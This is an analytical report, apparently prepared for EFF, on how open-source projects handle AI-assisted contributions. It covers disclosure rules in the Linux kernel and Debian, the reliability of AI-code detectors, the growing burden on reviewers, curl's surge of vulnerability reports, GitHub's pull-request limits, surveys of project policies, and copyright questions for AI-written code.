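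The kernel developers' guide to submitting changes once warned that not disclosing AI use could make a contribution harder to get accepted. Part of that guide appears in a record by syzbot, the kernel's automatic testing system. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, recommends that even projects that ban AI welcome people who submit AI-assisted work and gently explain why the project can't accept it.

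EFF could also set priorities by what a maintainer can see, such as the size of a change, and use disclosure only to guide the review. It would have to give up its general preference for human-written code, but it might not lose much, because it can apply that preference only to people who admit to using AI or make it obvious.

### Most AI use probably goes undisclosed

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) measured disclosure in 19 scientific projects by searching their commits and pull requests for statements about AI. In the median quantum computing project, 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 contained such a statement, versus 4.56% in the median mainstream scientific Python project. All eight mainstream projects ask about AI in their pull request forms, compared with three of the eleven quantum projects.

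These figures are lower bounds on actual use. If AI helped with even a fifth of the pull requests in that median Python project, more than three quarters of the use went undisclosed. A few people can also distort the totals. In one project, half of the year's commits (1,145) disclosed AI use, but one maintainer made 1,107 of them.

Linux kernel developers disclose AI use with a line that begins "Assisted-by". About 10% of the 18,533 commits in a recent version had one, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors left the line out deliberately, but many didn't know about the rule. EFF could fairly easily make more contributors aware of its own rule by adding a question to its pull request forms, though the low disclosure rate in the Python projects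 suggests that a question isn't enough.

Some projects don't want their commit history to mention AI use. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting AI and 3.5% required it. For pull request descriptions, more projects required disclosure (5.7%) than prohibited it (1.9%). Projects that ban crediting AI in commits may only dislike having product names in their permanent record.

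### The Linux kernel and Debian ask for less

That complaint changed the kernel's rule. Its disclosure line used to name the agent and the exact model, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, objected on 1 July that the project's history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, since most people outside the core group "will just not disclose". As a compromise, he proposed "Assisted-by: LLM", which would still alert reviewers who wanted to take special care. The version prepared for adoption, Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), adds that the model names gave "little or no useful information". The kernel's documentation had the shorter form by August.

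Maintainers disagreed about how useful the short form was. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, wanted only a signal that somebody had used an LLM so that he could review the change accordingly, and said that if people lied, "that's on them". David Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that without the line he couldn't tell whether anyone had used an LLM, and that with it he still didn't know how they had used it. Corbet (2026), who handled the patch, reported that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting changes. In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested the format "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would help with Hildenbrand's problem of not knowing how the LLM was used. Like PKP's sample answer, it shows the reviewer where AI was involved without naming a product.

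By October the kernel's developers were preparing to drop the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported this. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported the decision as made, but Linuxiac noted on 16 October that nobody had merged the change yet. Maintainers still want to know how people make their changes. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested putting the information in the cover letter, a message that introduces a set of changes and doesn't become part of the permanent record. LPAR's blogger complained that nobody could then tell whether a later defect came from an LLM. This would be less of a problem for EFF, because its nearest equivalent to a cover letter is the pull request description, which stays on GitHub.

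Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, wrote in November that AI had driven many of the latest fixes and that "we can just take it for granted". Once most changes involve AI, saying only that AI was used no longer helps a maintainer choose between them, but saying what the contributor checked still does.

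Debian's developers decided in August to encourage disclosure but "not require" it. They voted on eight proposals, and the winner beat the one with the "significant portion" threshold by 203 votes to 148. Debian (2026) counted 425 ballots in all. The proposals also differed on copyright, confidentiality and the general merits of AI, so the result doesn't show what developers thought about disclosure alone. Developers still expect contributors to understand, review and test AI-written work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, points out that reviewers still have the change itself as their evidence, as they did before.

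Under Debian's rule, contributors lose nothing officially by disclosing that they used AI, since the winning text doesn't give AI-assisted work a lower priority. But Debian can rely on trust more easily than EFF can. The voters came from Debian's 1,045 recognized developers, who have a reputation in the project to protect, while an EFF maintainer may be dealing with someone who contributes only once.

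### Software that tries to detect AI

If contributors won't say that they used AI, a project might try to detect it. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose LLMs on human-written code and code from seven AI models. Two of the dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, because they put almost every sample in the same class. The general-purpose LLMs did better, but their reliability depended on which LLM did the judging, which model had written the code and how the user had phrased the prompt. A detector that works on current models may also fail on later ones.

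*From Tokens to Files* (2026) measured false alarms on code from repositories that predate the widespread use of AI. The rate varied by programming language, and the highest was about ten times the overall rate. Djire tested only C++, Java and Python, so that study doesn't cover Rust, which Rayhunter is written in. An older benchmark, *Droid* (2025), found that two detectors that were good at catching disguised AI code struggled to recognize human-written code.

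*From Tokens to Files* found far more false alarms when a detector marked particular lines or blocks as AI-written than when it classified a whole file. EFF would need line- or block-level detection, because its contributors may submit an AI-written function as long as they wrote the comment above it themselves.

Detectors for ordinary prose have a better record, at least on longer texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays written before the release of ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled an essay as AI-written. But the error rates rose when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they included less confident verdicts as well. A comment that a volunteer wrote and an LLM polished is mixed text. It may also be only a dozen words long, which gives a detector much less text to analyze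 than an essay does.

### How many honest contributors a detector would accuse

Even a fairly accurate detector can accuse many innocent people if most people follow the rule. Suppose that EFF receives 1,000 contributions whose authors all say that they wrote the comments themselves. Assume that:

- an LLM actually wrote the comments in 100 of them
- the detector flags 80% of LLM-written comments
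- it also flags 5% of human-written comments

These rates are invented, and probably generous for such short texts.

| Who wrote the comments | Contributions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The contributor | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

The detector wrongly flags 45 honest contributors, who make up 36% of everyone it flags, and misses 20 people who broke the rule. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag only nine. But if all the contributions were in a programming language with a rate ten times higher, as in the worst case in *From Tokens to Files*, it would flag 90 honest people and 80 people who broke the rule.

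Checking each comment separately would also increase the number of false accusations. If every contribution had four comments, each with the original 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, an honest contributor would have a chance of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of at least one false alarm. About 167 of the 900 honest contributors would then face an accusation.

The same detector could still help EFF estimate how many people break the rule. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) corrects for a detector's errors by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share of samples flagged, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In this example that gives (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%, which is the true share. EFF would have to know both rates for its own kind of comments, and it still wouldn't know which contributors had broken the rule.

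### A rule on comments is no easier to enforce than a ban

EFF's doubts about enforcing a complete ban apply equally to its rule on human-written text. In one respect, that rule is even harder to enforce. A coding agent's name left in a commit would be strong evidence that someone had broken a complete ban, but EFF allows agents to write code, so the name doesn't show who wrote the comments.

During the kernel debate, Vlastimil Babka said it was "not possible to enforce" disclosure because people can simply deny using AI (quoted in a reply by Stoakes, 2026). A contributor can deny using an LLM for a comment just as easily. A maintainer who asks about the seven-minute wait can learn whether the contributor understands it, but not who wrote the comment.

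A rule can influence people even if it can't be enforced. The Debian developers who proposed a complete ban acknowledged that it would be hard to enforce, but they called their text "a statement of intent" and trusted others to follow it in good faith. Their proposal failed, but EFF relies on much the same good faith for its rules on comments and disclosure. If good faith is enough for those rules, the difficulty of enforcement can't be a decisive argument against a ban, and EFF's objection in principle to banning tools better explains why it chose not to ban them.

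Maintainers can reject a comment such as "Wait 420 seconds before trying again" and ask for one that explains the reason for the wait, without having to establish whether a person or an AI wrote it.

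## Reviewers' time and the limits on what they will review

Asking a contributor for a better comment takes a maintainer's time, and EFF says its teams lack time. A coding agent can write a change in minutes, but someone at EFF still has to read it, test it and decide whether millions of people should run it. LLVM's developers call unreviewed LLM output an "extractive contribution" because it shifts design and review work onto the people who receive it.

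GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers across the site merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026, while reviewing one "still takes a human about as long as it ever did." GitHub doesn't say how much of the growth came from AI. These counts also leave out pull requests that maintainers read and rejected, so they are a poor measure of wasted effort.

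### From eight changes a week to sixteen

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two maintainers of a program like Certbot can together spend ten hours a week on changes from outsiders. A volunteer needs four hours to write a change by hand but ten minutes with an agent, and because agents make it so easy, twice as many changes arrive. Either way, a maintainer needs an hour to review each one, including questions and a second look.

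| | Changes written by hand | Changes written by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's time per change | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Maintainer's time per change | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Changes submitted per week | 8 | 16 |
| Review hours needed per week | 8 | 16 |
| Review hours available per week | 10 | 10 |
| Growth of the backlog | None | 6 changes a week |

After ten weeks of agent-written changes, 60 are waiting for review. That is six weeks of work, so if the maintainers take changes in order, somebody who sends in a three-line fix will hear nothing for six weeks. Volunteers used to spend four times as long on a change as maintainers did, but maintainers now spend six times as long as volunteers.

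If agents saved volunteers time but the number of changes stayed at eight, the maintainers would still keep up. They would also keep up with 16 if they could review each one in 37.5 minutes, so it matters a lot whether a change arrives tested and well explained. If four of the 16 changes instead turned into the kind of rewrite that EFF fears, at three hours each, the week's work would rise from 16 hours to 24.

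EFF's preference for human-written code doesn't shorten the queue. If volunteers wrote six of the 16 changes by hand, the maintainers would review those first and have four hours left for the other ten. The backlog would still grow by six changes a week, but all six would be AI-written. To stop it growing, EFF has to reject changes, receive fewer, or receive ones that are easier to review. Rejecting six changes would itself take half an hour a week, at five minutes each to look at the change and write a polite refusal.

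### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software business whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

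The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company avoided a growing backlog mostly by using software to review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

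The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that reviewers approved without comment stayed at about half. Pull requests with the company's "created by AI" label took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than similar ones by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% measures waiting time, not hours worked, so it only weakly supports EFF's complaint that AI-written code is exhausting to review.

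The company had advantages that EFF doesn't have. Its reviewers could follow up with colleagues the next day, while an open source maintainer may never hear from a contributor again. The company could also add reviewers as it grew. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers' opinions and found that most respondents said they had more pull requests to review because of AI, and that most saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a source of pressure.

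Studies of agent-written pull requests in open source, summarized by He and colleagues, found that maintainers accept them less often than human-written ones but merge the accepted ones faster. A low acceptance rate takes up a small team's time, since reading and rejecting a change can take as long as reading and merging it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review in the public repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that share hardly changed after early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may have had less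 time for each line, or the code may have needed fewer remarks. The second explanation can't be ruled out, but the drop for code with no sign of AI suggests that a flood of submissions can affect review for everyone. Some of that code was probably AI-written too, since the study could only detect AI use that left a trace.

### What makes a change reasonably reviewable

EFF did not define "reasonably reviewable" in February. A workable definition is that a maintainer who knows the project can use the code, the tests and the contributor's explanation to decide in one sitting whether to accept the change.

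The time needed to review a change depends only partly on its size. A 1,200-line change that renames one function everywhere might take ten minutes to check, while a forty-line change to how Certbot stores private keys might take an afternoon. A change that fixes a bug, tidies up three unrelated files and adds a setting is hard to review even if it is short, because the maintainer has to work out which lines belong to which purpose.

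The current policy relies on size all the same, with its limit of about 400 lines. EFF cites no source for the number.

The figure matches an old rule of thumb. In the mid-2000s Jason Cohen studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco and published the results in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). Reviewers reported fewer defects per line as changes got longer. Cohen's company, SmartBear, which sold code review software, later recommended reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 500 lines an hour. At that speed 400 lines take at least 48 minutes, roughly the hour in the example above. EFF's developers may well have had this advice in mind, but that is a guess.

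Cohen could count only the defects that reviewers found. Fewer reported defects per line in a long change could mean that tired reviewers missed more of them, or that long changes had fewer per line to begin with. The reviewers were also reading their colleagues' handwritten code about twenty years ago. The study supports keeping changes short, but it can't show that 400 lines is the right limit for a stranger's AI-written code.

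Most pull requests probably fall well below the limit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and after the order to double output, the median AI-labeled one was 66 lines. EFF's limit is meant for the occasional very large pull request, such as one that adds a whole new feature nobody asked for.

EFF's limit on the size of pull requests conflicts slightly with another of its rules. A volunteer whose agent has written 1,200 lines could split them into three pull requests of 400, but EFF also gives lower priority to people who send several in a short time. The volunteer can avoid this by waiting for each part to be reviewed before sending the next. That is slower, but it lets a maintainer who dislikes the first part say so before anybody reviews the other 800 lines.

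### Whether AI-written code hides bugs

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is the closest current test of EFF's warning about hidden bugs. It measures whether an agent's change to a real open source project is good enough to merge. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open source maintainers helped build the tasks, and each took about 40 hours of work.

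Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains the grading. The agent works alone to fix one issue in a copy of a project. Its solution is then checked with tests it can't see and a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition says this method wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. If so, a good deal of the code that passed the older benchmark's checks was not acceptable, which is what EFF means by code that only looks right.

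Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the announcement's comparison. So even a leading model is far from producing a mergeable change every time on hard tasks.

This doesn't quite confirm EFF's claim. A change can fail because it ignores a project's naming style, and a maintainer will spot that at once. The tasks are also much harder than skipping a blank line in a settings file, something a current model would very probably get right. The benchmark is weaker evidence that AI-written code conceals bugs than that it often needs further work, which may be the bigger problem for a maintainer with ten hours a week.

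Evidence from daily use is mixed. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality at the company that doubled its output. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-labeled change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made about 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts as before, so people had more broken changes to undo.

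He and colleagues also caution that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that a revert happens only if somebody notices the problem. An invented reason for a seven-minute wait in Certbot wouldn't show up in any of these measures. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes the opposite pattern, in which people who use AI more are also more likely to roll back changes they have released. The earlier studies that He and colleagues review also had mixed results. Some found that AI tools made code more complex or that developers soon had to rewrite agents' code, while a controlled experiment found that programmers had no more trouble extending AI-assisted code than other code.

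EFF's description therefore fits the models of 2025 better than the best models of late 2026. It hasn't become false, because volunteers don't all use the best models, and the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues suggests that people are poor at spotting the remaining errors. If bugs become rarer but no easier to see, a reviewer has to read just as carefully to find fewer of them.

### How curl's problem changed during 2026

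curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, runs on billions of devices. Its experience is often told as a story about worthless AI submissions, but by the end of 2026 that version was badly out of date. It also concerns reports of security flaws and not pull requests. In January Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote that the project had not yet seen the same trouble with pull requests.

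curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities. From 2019 the program led to 87 confirmed ones and cost more than $100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had turned out to be real, but in 2025 the figure fell below 5% as people sent in long, convincing, AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist. curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the reason for making things up. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, describes what happened next. From about March the reports became good, and they kept coming. By late May the project was getting more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

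Stenberg (2026) had already named this period in April, in his post *High-Quality Chaos*. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15% to 16% of reports are again confirmed as vulnerabilities, and nearly all reports show signs of AI assistance.

Valid reports were harder on the team than false ones because each required a patch, research into when the flaw first appeared, and a detailed public warning, whereas a maintainer could close a false report after disproving it. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on this, and he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

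The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July. They used some of the time to review pull requests that had been waiting, which shows how one kind of submission can crowd out another when the same few people handle both. The relief was temporary, and Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that they had 22 vulnerabilities to fix in the release of 14 October.

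On 5 November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers' verdicts, according to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, were:

- five real vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 ordinary bugs
- three that were not bugs at all
- one that was completely wrong, and whose suggested repair would have created the flaw it warned about

So 41 of the 45 were about real problems, though mostly ones that no user had ever run into. Many came with a suggested patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study an overly long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg published the results.

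Stenberg now says that worthless reports are "practically gone" and that the new challenge is "much harder: high volume, high quality." Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers can help, even though attackers can read the reports too. He expects this to spread the work among more people but not to reduce the work per report.

EFF could face the same change. Even if contributors' code has fewer hidden bugs, EFF's maintainers could still receive more good contributions than they can review.

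### Limiting what strangers can submit

Maintainers can now restrict contributions without judging each one. In February, GitHub announced settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change its code (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Since late June, a project can also let only collaborators open issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026).

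A milder setting limits how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once. Someone who reaches the limit has to close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). In August, GitHub extended the setting to all of an organization's repositories together (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026), which would suit a group like EFF with several small projects.

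Some projects quickly adopted the limit on open pull requests per user. A maintainer of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long sent in many near-identical changes and that AI had sped this up. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) reported that GRASS, a mapping program, was leaving its list of exempt people empty for the time being, so that the limit would still protect the project if someone hijacked a trusted contributor's account.

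The setting helps only when individual contributors have several pull requests open on the same project. A limit of one cuts the queue from 16 to four if four people have four open each, but does nothing if 16 people have one each. It also doesn't stop somebody from sending one poor change to each of several hundred projects. GitHub acknowledges this gap and says it is exploring ways to close it.

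A limit of one or two pull requests per contributor would enforce EFF's rule against submitting several in a short time, and contributors would know how many are allowed. It would also apply to people who write code by hand, so nobody would gain by hiding their use of AI. Closing pull requests to outsiders would save far more time, but it would also exclude the volunteer with the blank line in a settings file and the community that EFF says it wants to build.

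### Letting AI do the reviewing

If AI can write code faster than people can read it, perhaps AI should read it too. This is a serious objection, because current models are good at finding faults. The company Aisle used AI tools to find at least 35 vulnerabilities in curl, which skilled people had been checking for decades. Anthropic's scanning service found a flaw in curl that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg ranks the flaw among the worst in a long time. An AI reviewer that capable would surely notice that an error in `renew()` ends the retry function early.

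Some companies have ruled out human review entirely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that StrongDM, which sells access-control software, includes the line "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions to coding agents. Developers in the study said AI review improved quality and speed, and they used it to understand pull requests and decide where to look first. But those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty in keeping up. The teams with the most work may have been the most likely to adopt it, so this doesn't prove that AI review saves no time. The developers also worried about relying on it too much.

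In the earlier example, an AI reviewer that caught routine mistakes before a person looked might cut the maintainer's review time from an hour to 35 minutes per change. The 16 weekly changes would then take a little over nine hours, and the backlog would stop growing. EFF's policy allows this because its limits on AI apply to contributors, not its own maintainers. But it would be awkward for EFF to send volunteers an AI's questions while insisting, as a matter of courtesy, that they answer in their own words.

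Other parts of reviewing are harder to hand over to an AI. Someone has to decide whether Certbot should have the new feature and who will maintain it in five years. An AI can advise on that, but EFF is accountable to its users for the decision. Somebody also has to check the AI's findings, particularly in security software, since one of the 45 in Anthropic's batch was badly wrong.

Better AI review would also strengthen EFF's remark that it could generate code itself. In the example, the agent works for ten minutes and the review takes an hour, so a volunteer who sends in only an agent's code saves EFF ten minutes out of 70. EFF's own developer could run the same agent, correct it on the spot and avoid exchanging messages with a stranger, though a colleague should still review the result.

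In November someone published an AI-written version of curl in the programming language Rust and put the cost at $8,600. Stenberg counted 340,000 lines of code and commented that "Writing code once was never the big deal with software". Reading it once at 400 lines an hour would take 850 hours, or 85 weeks for the two maintainers with ten hours a week between them. While the AI agents were converting the code, curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the Rust version has none of those fixes.

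A volunteer who has tested the fix on their own server and says exactly what they checked might cut the maintainer's review from an hour to 40 minutes. That would save EFF 20 minutes, twice the ten minutes saved by the code.

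## How other projects draw the line, and the question of copyright

EFF accepts AI-written code with conditions, as do most of the popular projects that have written rules on it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations and classified all 281 by hand. As a check, two of the researchers separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed 90% of the time.

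| Rule | Share of the 281 policies | EFF's current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% | Yes, at a lower priority |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% | No |
| Demands close human involvement, such as review and testing | 67.3% | Yes |
| Requires disclosure | 48.8% | Yes |
| Forbids AI in communication | 27.8% | Yes, in replies to maintainers |
| Permits AI in communication | 13.9% | No |

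EFF's position on code is therefore the usual one, and a sizable minority of projects share its ban on AI-written replies. More than half of the policies don't mention communication, but among those that do, about twice as many forbid AI as permit it. The developers of Vector, a program that collects and routes log data, encourage contributors to use AI but still ask them to "keep conversations human".

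These figures describe written policies, which most popular projects don't seem to have. Hora and colleagues found none in 1,755 of the 2,000 projects. They would probably have missed EFF's rules too, because they searched files stored with the code and EFF publishes its rules on a web page.

EFF seems unusual in giving AI-written code lower priority. Hora and colleagues identified ten measures that projects take against poor AI contributions, and lowering their priority isn't among them. The most common measures are closing pull requests with little or no review, banning the contributors, and refusing work from unsupervised agents. Lower priority is milder than rejection, but EFF applies it even to good AI-written work, whereas projects mostly use the harsher measures against bad work. Deno's developers don't penalize AI use, but they reject a pull request if they suspect that the contributor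 hid it. That gives people a better reason to disclose AI use than EFF's rule does, though the developers may wrongly suspect someone who used none.

Many projects have changed their rules, as EFF did in the spring. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that developers had revised 51% of them. The median length of the revised files grew from 45 lines to 50, a much smaller change than EFF's. Only 31 of the 196 commits came with a clear reason, most often to control quality or clarify disclosure. One project extended its rules to documentation, and another removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests.

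It is less certain that projects are becoming more permissive. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI. The rise to 83.3% may only reflect the larger sample, which for the first time included rules from projects' instruction files for coding agents. Projects with such files are presumably more open to AI than most.

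### Projects that treat text differently from code

The study can't show how many projects split code from text as EFF does, because Hora and colleagues counted documentation, commits and pull requests together with code. A project that lets an LLM write its code but not its manual would appear among those that permit AI. Their figures for communication cover discussions, reviews and feedback, so they are relevant to EFF's rule on replies but not to its rule on code comments.

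Individual policies are more helpful here, and they differ a good deal.

| Project | AI-written code | AI-written documentation | Descriptions of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Accepted at a lower priority | Ruled out in the February announcement, but not clearly in the current policy | A person must write commit descriptions |
| Linebender | Accepted with disclosure, unless an LLM generated the whole pull request | Accepted with disclosure | No AI-generated pull request descriptions |
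| PROJ | Undecided | Accepted if a person checks and edits it | PROJ strongly recommends that people write their own |
| NLnet Labs | Not accepted | Not accepted | Contributors must use their own words |

PROJ, a library that converts map coordinates, almost reverses EFF's rule. Its developers accept LLM-drafted documentation but haven't decided whether to accept LLM-written code. This makes some sense, because a user who spots a mistake in the manual can report it, while a small error in the code might move every point on a map by a few meters without anyone noticing.

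Linebender's policy is closer to EFF's. Linebender accepts AI-written code but not AI-generated pull request descriptions, and it gives a reason that EFF doesn't. Its rule of thumb is that nobody should ask another person to read text that takes longer to read than it took to create. A generated description fails that test, since an LLM can write in seconds what a maintainer reads in minutes. Generated code fails it too, so Linebender expects contributors to review their own AI-assisted pull requests with as much effort as they would put into reviewing another person's work. This means a contributor has to spend time on the code before a maintainer does.

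SearXNG, a search engine that combines results from other search engines, also has different rules for code and prose. It allows AI help with code if the person's share of the change is larger than the AI's, but it requires "fully human-written" issues and pull request descriptions. It makes an exception for translation if the English stays close to the contributor's own wording. The Rust Project's policy is probably closest to the one EFF announced in February, because it bans LLM-created text in documentation and non-trivial code comments but allows LLM help with at least some of the code.

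Unlike the EFF's policy, the *LLM Policy* (2026) of NLnet Labs, a Dutch organization that writes software for internet infrastructure, requires people to write all code as well as all documentation. Contributors may still use an LLM to analyze or review code, and a bug report may include an LLM's suggested fix because it can help the developers find the fault.

*Maintaining the love for coding in the time of AI* (Band, 2026) explains the ban. An agent can produce 4,000 lines of plausible code for NLnet Labs while its user gets coffee, but the developers would then have to maintain that code for years. Band compares this to being given a "free puppy". The developers also used to discuss design choices with the person who had made them, but now contributors almost always answer questions about the code with something that begins "I dunno".

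EFF shares NLnet Labs' complaint about contributors who can't explain their code, but a ban on AI-written code could hurt EFF more because its Rayhunter project relies much more on volunteers. In 25 years, NLnet Labs received few outside contributions beyond small corrections, and its own teams plan and write nearly everything.

### Restrictions by hosting services

In the summer of 2026, two services that host free software projects went further than most of the projects did. Members of Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, voted by 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects in its terms of use. About half of the active members voted. "Vibe-coded" generally describes software that an AI writes from a person's instructions with little human attention to the code.

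Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, give partly practical reasons. Some AI-built projects with one developer and virtually no users consume as much computing power as Codeberg's largest community projects. Demand from AI companies has also raised storage prices, and a drive that once cost Codeberg €700 now costs €3,700. Their social objection is that people who use LLMs tend to write single-use programs from scratch instead of sharing and improving existing ones.

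SourceHut, a smaller service, followed in August. Its staff decided after a discussion with users. In *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, DeVault (2026) also mentions wasted computing power but describes the reasons as "more about politics and ethics than anything else".

EFF keeps its code on GitHub, so neither decision binds it. Both decisions also concern whole projects. If Certbot moved to Codeberg, a few AI-written fixes probably wouldn't make it vibe-coded, since people have maintained it for years. Codeberg's concern about programs that nobody else uses doesn't really apply to EFF's volunteers either, because a fix to Certbot improves a program that many people already use.

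### Why free software depends on copyright

Copyright gives projects another reason to restrict AI-written code, though EFF doesn't rely on it. A free software license is a copyright holder's permission to use, change and share a program on certain terms. If code has no copyright, it is in the public domain and nobody can attach terms to it, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). That includes copyleft terms, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to pass on the same freedoms.

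EFF releases some of its work under the GNU General Public License, the best-known copyleft license. Suppose the retry function with the seven-minute wait were part of one of those programs and an agent had written all of it. A company might be able to copy the function into a closed product, and EFF would have no copyright in it to enforce. The company still couldn't freely take the rest of the program, which people wrote.

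The question of copyright hardly matters for a five-line function. The developers of Godot, a program for making games, presume that changes of 15 lines or less are trivial and say that such changes generally can't be copyrighted. The problem would become serious if agents wrote most of a program, because a copyleft license would then protect only the remaining parts.

FSFE explains the legal difficulty using the distinction between an idea and its expression. Disney owns the copyright to *The Lion King*, for example, but nobody can own the idea of *Hamlet* with lions. Programmers used to supply both the idea and the expression, but a volunteer who tells an AI agent that renewals fail at night may have supplied only the idea.

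### The current position in the United States

US courts and officials agree that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. In the main case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that his AI system had made on its own. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, holding that the law requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal and gave no reason (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court could still consider the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

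Thaler's case doesn't help much with ordinary software, because people usually contribute something to the code they submit, and the harder question is how much they must contribute for copyright to apply. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* quotes the Copyright Office's conclusion that copyright "does not extend to purely AI-generated material", which leaves mixed work to be decided case by case.

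A court in Colorado may soon give a fuller answer. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the state fair, and the Copyright Office refused to register it. In a January court filing, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) argued that Allen's prompts were ideas and that choosing among the results didn't make him their author, however much effort he put in. Allen replies that photographers receive copyright even when chance plays a part in their pictures. The government answers that he could have registered his own later Photoshop edits if he had disclaimed the AI-generated parts. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit expect the ruling to be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*). The case was still pending on 7 July (Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*, 2026).

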